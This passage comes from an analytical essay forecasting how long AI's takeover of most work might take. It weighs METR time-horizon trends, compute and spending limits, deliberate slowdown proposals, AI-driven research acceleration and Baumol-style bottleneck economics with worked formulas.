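The 12 years stand out, partly because the survey ends in 2025, before the models that did so well on freelance projects. The survey also gave each model all the information it needed in a single prompt and limited replies to 700 words, so it could not measure the main advance since then, AI's ability to work through a long job using files and software. But it covers far more occupations than the other measures, and its slow pace is a reason not to read too much into a test on which scores happen to be rising quickly.

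Mertens and colleagues also found that AI's success rates were fairly similar across kinds of work, ranging from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the text-based part of installation and repair work. At the rate of improvement the survey measured, the kind of work furthest behind trails the one furthest ahead by a little over two years, far less than the decades between chess and mathematics. This favours the picture of one general model improving at everything. However, the sample is somewhat biased towards that result, because the researchers left out the work AI is worst at by including only tasks on which an earlier language model had estimated that AI would save at least 10% of the time.

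### How task length fits in

METR has tried to capture the whole range of difficulty in one number, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. It estimates this by timing skilled people on software tasks and having models attempt the same tasks. METR (2026) found that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019. For recent models, the usually quoted pace is a doubling every four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

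If length were all that made work difficult, we could calculate the duration directly from these rates. Going from one-hour tasks to projects that take a working year of 2,000 hours is 11 doublings, which would take from three years and eight months to just under six years.

The test is now almost too easy to measure the best models. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best model to reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 66 hours), up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier. By June, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's time horizon, even with 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,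 2026), therefore adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Statisticians have found that the trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that equal multiples of task length are not always equal steps in ability. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours.

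Outside software, the length of a task may have little effect on whether AI succeeds at it. In METR's original data, making a task ten times as long would cut AI's success rate from 60% to about 34%. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the rate would fall only to about 53%. They call the first pattern a "crashing wave", because AI goes quickly from failing at tasks of a given length to succeeding at them, and the second a "rising tide", because AI improves at short and long tasks together. Doubling times are misleading in the second pattern, because a slight improvement is enough for AI to reach the same success rate on much longer tasks. The survey data imply that task length doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figure, even though success rates rise by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

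### The case for a long tail

All these tests cover only work that somebody could turn into a test. The best argument for a slow transition is that the remaining work is much harder for AI to learn.

One such difference is how often a learner finds out whether it did well. Christiano told Patel in 2023 that a language model learning to predict the next word gets a correction at every word, while a model learning to do a month-long job, picking up the context as a person would, gets far fewer. He thought that, in the worst case, the compute needed for training could rise in proportion to the length of the job. A working month is about 10,000 minutes, so going from one-minute tasks to month-long ones would then multiply training compute by about 10,000. That increase of four orders of magnitude would by itself account for all of Davidson's gap.

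The evidence since then is against the worst case, at least for software. Task lengths have grown steadily, and models trained largely on shorter work have managed longer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Projects of several weeks still seem too long for AI to handle. In June, METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate them, and saw it make poor choices about which results to pay attention to.

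The other difference is how easily anyone can check the result. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is simple for a proof or a program that has to pass a test, but nobody can quickly tell whether a research direction was a good choice. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

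Models also fell short on METR's new tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Checkability cannot be the whole explanation. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. Such code is fairly easy to test. Progress was faster on the Remote Labor Index than on any other measure in the table, even though its freelance projects include animations and building designs, which have no automatic test.

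The length of the transition depends more on whether AI's lag on open-ended work is growing than on whether the lag exists. If AI stays two years further behind on open-ended work than on checkable work, the lag adds two years to the transition. The lag would have to keep growing to add decades.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the task lengths that METR's method would give for recent models at an 80% success rate, and compared them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's doubling rates real work would be between 20 months and a little under three years behind. He also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, which is some evidence that real work is falling further behind.

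Four months is a short period, and an 80% success rate is hard to measure reliably on real work. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil, no AI could reach 80% on tasks of any length. The OpenAI data also show success rates on half-day tasks more than doubling in seven months, which does not look like stagnation. On the hardest of METR's open-ended tasks, designing evaluations, Newsroom America reports that newer models are "borderline above the bar", having been "clearly below" it a year earlier. These ratings show improvement but are too coarse to show whether it is keeping pace, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

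A long tail could also consist of ordinary tasks that AI gets right most of the time. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will give usable answers to 88–97% of the tasks they studied, but that nearly perfect performance at the level of an average worker might take until 2035. They regard even this as a fast scenario. In their data the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so getting from one failure in ten to one in a hundred would take seven to nine years. An AI that fails one time in ten can already do most of the work where mistakes do little harm and a person corrects the rest, but in surgery or air traffic control AI could not take over until those extra years had passed.

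## Whether AI progress slows down or speeds up on the way

The length of the transition can be estimated by dividing the gap between partly able and fully able AI by today's speed of progress, but the estimate is right only if that speed lasts. An earlier change in speed affects the total more because more of the gap remains. A slowdown just after the transition begins lengthens almost all of it, while one that comes when AI has nearly closed the gap adds little time.

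### Limits on chips, power, money and data

AI has improved partly because developers use several times as much computing power each year as the year before, and that growth cannot continue indefinitely. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as inputs whose growth could soon slow.

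In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put 2024 spending on Nvidia's AI chips at about $100 billion and used $10 trillion a year, a tenth of world output, as a generous figure for future spending. Epoch AI's estimates of growth in computing power range from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year. If a dollar buys about a third more computing each year, spending has to grow 1.9- to 2.5-fold a year to sustain that growth. By this rough arithmetic, spending would pass $1 trillion in 2027 or 2028 and $10 trillion between 2029 and 2031.

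Estimates based on electricity use give similar dates. By Erdil's figures, Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about four million of its H100s. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting cooling and the rest of the server, so running them all took under six gigawatts. If the energy used per calculation falls as fast as the price per calculation, AI would need a tenth of the world's electricity, about 350 gigawatts, between 2029 and 2031. Local shortages could come sooner, because companies can buy chips faster than anyone can build power lines.

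Chip supply may already be tightening. Sales of computing power have grown far more slowly since 2024 than in 2023, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks the price of computing may be trending up. The shortage limits the number of AI workers that can run at once more than it limits the training of any one model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2024, they could do that many calculations in about two hours, even at a third of full speed.

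It is harder to predict when data will limit progress, because developers create data as well as collect it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, while better models cut it 3.7-fold. Without the gains from data, efficiency would have grown about 24% a year instead of 88%. These models used at most about a millionth of the computing of a leading model, so the proportions may not hold for larger models. If they do, running out of ways to improve data would end most of this growth in efficiency.

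In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites OpenAI's latest measurements as evidence that developers are still getting gains from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

If spending on chips stops growing around 2030, cheaper chips alone would raise computing power by about 32% a year, which gives a 10-to-90 span of 18 years in the two-rate model. If algorithms also kept doubling in efficiency every 10 to 16 months, as in the estimates Davidson cited, and each chip did correspondingly more work, the span would be only four to six years. Limits on hardware therefore produce a transition of decades only if software progress also slows.

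AI progress might slow down because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Each further improvement takes more work, and AI companies have kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips for experiments. If money ran short, they would have to stop adding people and chips while ideas kept getting harder to find.

### Erdil's case for a long slowdown

Erdil expects growth to slow before AI reaches any hard limit. He estimates that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, and he treats AI revenue of that size as the sign that AI has automated that work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its early 2025 pace, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But growth that fast rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

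Erdil therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If AI revenue has to double seven more times and the first doubling takes a year, all seven take seven years at a constant pace. If each doubling instead takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, they take 26 years, and the last one takes eight and a half. He was forecasting a date, but the slowdown also lengthens the transition itself, since about 20 of the 26 years come after revenue has passed a tenth of the target.

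So far, growth in chip sales has slowed, as Erdil expected, but growth in AI companies' revenue has not. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI has grown faster each year since 2024, and in the first eight months of 2026 it grew at an annualized rate of more than sixfold. Under Erdil's rule, growth would have fallen throughout this period. But internet revenue kept doubling for ten years before it slowed, so three years of accelerating growth do not rule out a similar slowdown later.

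### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments could also choose to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to do so in September 2026 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The AI Futures Project has published a detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026.

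Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize a plan in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI research and verify each other's compliance. The two countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, at the level where AI outperforms top human experts, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

Even under this plan, people would lose most of their work within about a decade. Countries would limit their economies to doubling once a year and enforce the limit with tradable permits for computing power. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs, compared with about 60% of adults today. The plan mainly delays the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence, and expert-level AI is enough to replace most workers.

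A slowdown would stretch the transition over decades only if it stopped AI progress before AI could do most work. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would change the world over about 20 years as much as the internet did.

OpenAI's chief scientist makes a milder proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He suggests common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would not train models beyond a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

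But models can improve in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) found that among downloadable models with the same loss, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss would at most roughly double the length of the transition.

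Progress can also build up unused during a slowdown, which could make the transition start later but take less time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a cap but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms, which they could use all at once if the cap ended. Kokotajlo has the same worry about chips. If Plan A broke down, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when it began, so he wants them to destroy the data centres built in the meantime.

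### When AI research speeds itself up

Research feedback is the loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. It accelerates progress if the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Let E be cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has ever put into AI software, and let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI gets out of each chip. Suppose that every doubling of E produces r doublings of S:

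S = E^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time S doubles, AI does twice as much research per month. But every doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the feedback fades. Here is one example with r above 1 and one with r below 1, both with a first doubling that takes six months.

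| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 1 year |
| Third | 3 months | 2 years |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 4 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 20 months | over 500 years |

In the first case, AI achieves ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in less than two years without any new chips. In the second case, further progress soon depends almost entirely on adding chips. Taken literally, r = 2 implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months, so r must fall at some point as software approaches the best that the hardware allows.

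Past progress is only a rough guide to r. Algorithms improved while companies were adding both researchers and computing power, and nobody knows exactly how much each contributed. Crediting all of the improvement to researchers overestimates r for a future in which only the number of AI researchers grows.

### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

Researchers have to test their ideas, and that takes chips. Erdil argues that if AI multiplied the amount of thinking without adding computing power and data for experiments, the loop of AI speeding up AI research would probably fizzle out.

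His argument changes the condition for acceleration. Suppose research speed is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, a Cobb–Douglas formula in which both matter equally. With fixed chips, doubling software efficiency makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. In the fast case in the table, the doublings would continue at one every six months. If labour and computing power were stronger complements than this, extra AI researchers would eventually add almost nothing.

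One answer is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can test twice as many such models. If efficiency gains multiply experiments as much as they multiply labour, the threshold falls back to r = 1. Erdil replies that many important innovations work only at a large scale, so tests on small models will not find them. McCandlish's disclosure weakens this reply somewhat. If training a leading model takes only a small part of the chips available, a company may be able to run several tests close to full size.

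AI may also choose better experiments. The AI Futures Project expects the fastest acceleration to come from "research taste", the skill of picking promising directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Someone with excellent taste might learn from ten experiments what others learn from a hundred. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, says companies with almost unlimited AI labour could also move into kinds of research that need less computing. The objection is therefore good evidence that ten times as many researchers will not produce ten times the progress, but it is not good evidence that feedback must weaken.

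### How the AI Futures Model puts these pieces together

The model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding at a leading AI company. The original version extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It then adjusts for growth in computing power and staff, for help from AI, and for the possibility that each doubling of task length is easier than the one before.

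In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, the company no longer needs human researchers, and progress either speeds up or slows down. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. Better coding helps less and less, because experiments have to wait for chips.

The inputs to the Timelines Update forecasts have changed substantially within a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the task length at which AI could automate coding, from three years of work to one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to estimate when AI reaches that threshold, one based on how much it speeds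 up programmers and the other on revenue. They were added partly because nobody knows which task length, if any, corresponds to fully automated coding.

METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted its figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, had given this less than a 4% chance. They reran the model, kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, and moved their forecasts of AI that could replace the best researchers earlier, to 2027.

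The failed prediction is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to trust the model less. If the model's structure is wrong, the few simulations that happen to match today's speed may still be wrong about later progress. The model's developers could not settle on an explanation for the error. The original model also leaves out data shortages, which would slow progress, and AI's help in designing and making chips, which would speed it up.

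### Measured effects on research speed

Randomised experiments have found modest effects. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. In a second trial, METR (2026) found that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both of these estimates include no effect. The true benefit could be much larger, because some of the programmers and tasks that AI helps most never entered the second trial.

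AI companies report far bigger changes. Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Opinions are even less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and asked for a larger sample and more detailed questions.

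A more direct approach is to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with access to the company's internal data. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

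The result depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic may have each got the same one-time boost at different times. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced large-scale training in reasoning, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI also found a general acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, when AI could do much less of the research. A one-time boost would leave progress at a new steady speed, whereas research feedback would keep increasing that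 speed.

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) estimates this speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better software, so software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total rate. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers have to work six to nine times as fast. Cotra widens this range to four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about the starting figures. Since ideas also run out faster, she settles on roughly ten times, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

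By the same formula, doubling the pace again would require software to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as it originally did. Researchers would have to work 30 to 49 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. That is about five times the speed-up needed for the first doubling. The world's capacity for running AI agents recently grew by nearly that much, 4.6-fold, in a single year.

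### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss is low when a model gives high probability to the words or symbols that come next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next word or symbol used to rise about 2% a year and now rises about 17%.

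A late start on reasoning training cannot explain this, because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But one plausible explanation does not involve AI doing research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

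If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the recent slope. METR's two rates imply an average fall of about 0.05 a year from late 2022 to late 2026, which is roughly twice the earlier rate, while the recent rate is seven times the earlier one. However, 机器之心 reports that loss also dropped sharply in a model Anthropic had not released by November, and problems specific to OpenAI would not explain that. But one model is not enough to establish a trend, and Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's small test sample may have distorted OpenAI's curve.

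Loss also does not translate directly into ability to do work. Two broad indexes of AI ability do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs, a skill that predicting the next symbol does not test. Improvements in loss do not justify dividing the length of the transition by seven until they show up in completed work. The ability indexes support dividing it by about two, based on the best recent pace at most companies, which would shorten a four-year gap to two years.

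## Tasks that limit the output of all the others

A desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times as productive. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), uses this comparison to explain why AI could improve very fast without changing the economy equally fast. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that computers can invert a matrix, a grid of numbers, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

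A bottleneck is a task that is still slow or still done by people, and that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers about future growth to bottlenecks. Bottlenecks are also the main theoretical reason to expect the transition to take decades.

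### The production function

Suppose that output depends on n equally important tasks. Let yᵢ be the amount of task i that gets done, as a multiple of the amount before AI. Total output Y, also as a multiple of its level before AI, is

Y = [ (1/n) × Σ yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Σ adds up the terms for all n tasks. The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, firms use about σ% less of it relative to the other. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, because σ stays the same whatever the quantities.

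If σ is 1, each task keeps a fixed share of total spending whatever it costs, as in the imagined economy above. (The formula is undefined at exactly 1 but approaches this case as σ nears 1.) If σ is above 1, firms can replace expensive tasks with cheap ones and spend more on the cheap ones. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and having more of one cannot make up for a lack of another.

At σ = 0.5 both exponents are −1, and the formula becomes

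Y = n / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/yₙ)

Suppose ten workers each do one of ten tasks, so that every y is 1 and so is Y. If AI makes nine of the tasks free and unlimited, nine of the ten fractions 1/y fall to zero. If the nine displaced workers then do nothing else, Y is 10/1, or 10. If they all move to the tenth task and are as good at it as the worker already on it, its y rises to 10, and Y is 10/(1/10), or 100.

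More generally, let u be the share of tasks that people still do. Free AI on the other tasks multiplies output by at most (1/u)^(σ/(1 − σ)) if workers don't change tasks, and by at most (1/u)^(1/(1 − σ)) if all the displaced workers move to the tasks people still do. The table gives these limits when people still do a tenth of the tasks.

| Elasticity σ | Workers stay in their old tasks | Workers move to the remaining tenth |
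|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

### Most of the tasks, little of the value

In a competitive market, the same equation implies that each task's share of income is proportional to yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ), which is 1/yᵢ when σ is 0.5. Suppose AI does a thousand times as much of each of the nine tasks as people used to. If none of the displaced workers move to the one task left to people, that task earns 99% of all income. If they all move to it, it earns 92%.

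AI does most of the tasks in this economy, but human work accounts for most of the value. When tasks are complements and AI does a fixed set of them, faster growth in AI output lowers AI's share of the total, whereas in the two-rate model it always raised that share. The share falls because AI's products become so cheap that people spend less on them. AI can gain a larger share of the value only by taking over new tasks faster than prices fall for the tasks it already does.

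The next table shows what happens as AI takes over more tasks. The elasticity is again 0.5, AI does 100 times the old amount of each task it takes over, and displaced workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks.

| AI's share of tasks | AI's share of value | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2% | 3.9 |
| 75% | 11% | 14 |
| 90% | 47% | 53 |
| 97% | 92% | 94 |
| 100% | 100% | 100 |

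If AI takes over another five percentage points of tasks every year, the 10-to-90 span by number of tasks is 16 years. AI's share of value reaches 10% only when it does about 74% of the tasks, nearly 13 years after it did 10% of them. That share reaches 90% four and a half years later. In this example, bottlenecks make the transition by value start much later and then go much faster. If AI never got past 90% of tasks, its share of value would stop at 47%, so the span by value would be undefined.

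### From Baumol to weak links

The economist William Baumol described the underlying problem in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories produce far more per worker. Musicians' wages still have to rise roughly in line with factory wages, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Spending shifts towards the activities that have improved least, which increasingly determine how fast the whole economy can grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

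In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in a model in which machines gradually take over tasks. Bottlenecks could limit growth even after extensive automation, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research. Charles Jones now calls the remaining tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. His usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 when a rubber seal failed.

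*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, the share of income going to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital rose only from 35% to 42%. Machines have done most of the tasks for decades, but workers still get more than half of the income.

Two opposing forces kept the income shares so stable. Moving a task from people to machines raises capital's share, while making machines better at the tasks they already do lowers it. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any new tasks, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. At least 87% of productivity growth, meaning growth in output beyond what extra workers and equipment explain, would also have been lost.

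They also consider what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at all the work people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by only 18%. This figure assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they did the remaining human work as well as the people already doing it, the same formula would give a 48% rise.

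### Evidence on the elasticity

No study has measured σ for tasks that AI does. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on research into how easily firms replace workers with equipment. Gechert and colleagues review this research and argue for an average of 0.3, while Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. When equipment gets cheaper, firms respond partly by automating more tasks, so these figures should be higher than the elasticity between tasks themselves.

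In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a study for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which goes back to an estimate by Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates are above 1, which would mean there is no limit on output.

The best evidence for a value below 1 comes from computers. As computing power grew rapidly, the share of American business income that went to computers and related technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price plummeted.

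But past computers could not do most of what people do, so their history may be weak evidence about machines that can. Firms also find more ways around a scarce input when they have longer to look, so estimates based on short periods may be too low for a transition that takes decades. An elasticity below 1 seems likely, but its exact value is very uncertain. The limit on output in the first table is nearly 400 times as high at an elasticity of 0.75 as at 0.3.

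### How slow the growth explosion is

Jones and Tonetti use their estimates to simulate the future. In their model, new ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply, and the extra output pays for more research. This loop speeds up growth, though weak links limit how much.

If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result implies that growth would exceed anything in history well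 before that point.

According to the paper, these numbers may change. Coey quotes figures from around the same time in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and explodes some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fast case.

The simulations start with automation at its slow historical pace, which accounts for much of the result, although the rates rise over time. In American business since 1950, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and in the computer industry since 1987 about 4.2%. At a constant rate x, people's share of tasks falls from 90% to 10% in (ln 9)/x years, which is about 130 years at the first rate and 52 at the second. For the fall to take ten years, the rate would have to be 22% a year.

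Even those levels are uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation were half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. To work out how long the transition will take, we need to know how fast AI will take over tasks as well as the elasticity, and an average over past technologies such as tractors, typewriters and spreadsheets is weak evidence about that speed.

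### When the bottleneck is building AI

A bottleneck can also slow the production of AI itself. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy with three kinds of worker. Replaceable workers, such as coders and data analysts, compete with AI but can also help build it, for example by testing it. Builders, such as software architects, are needed to make AI, and it cannot replace them. The rest, such as nurses, neither build AI nor compete with it.

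At first, AI is too expensive for anyone to use. Once its productivity passes a first threshold, AI firms start hiring builders away from other firms. This drives up builders' wages and keeps AI from taking over all at once. The transition ends at a second threshold, when AI has taken over all the replaceable work outside the AI industry.

The distance between the thresholds depends mainly on b, the share of the cost of building AI that goes to replaceable workers. If all three kinds of worker are equally important in ordinary production, the second threshold divided by the first is

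((2 − b)/b)^(1 − b)

This ratio measures how much AI's productivity has to grow, so converting it into years requires a growth rate. The last column assumes that productivity doubles every year.

| Replaceable workers' share of the cost of building AI | Growth in AI productivity needed | Length of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | immediate |
| 50% | 1.7-fold | 0.8 years |
| 10% | 14-fold | 3.8 years |
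| 1% | 189-fold | 7.6 years |
| 0% | unlimited | endless |

The transition never ends if only irreplaceable workers build AI. Replaceable workers then have no other jobs to move to, so they keep their old ones at ever lower wages. Even for the transition to last 30 years at yearly doubling, replaceable workers would have to account for only about two billionths of the cost of building AI. AI already writes much of the code at leading AI companies, so it is hard to argue that no part of building AI is replaceable.

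Even the endless transition goes from 10% to 90% quickly. With three equally large groups and a first threshold of 1, AI's share of the replaceable work is (A − 1)/(A + 1), where A is AI's productivity. The share rises from 10% to 90% as A grows from 1.2 to 19, which takes four years if A doubles every year. After that, the share keeps approaching 100% but never reaches it. A monopoly in AI would also lengthen the transition, by keeping prices high and restricting supply.

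AI never dominates this economy by value, because each kind of work keeps a fixed share of spending. AI's share therefore cannot rise above the third of output that went to replaceable work at the start.

### Three scenarios to 2030

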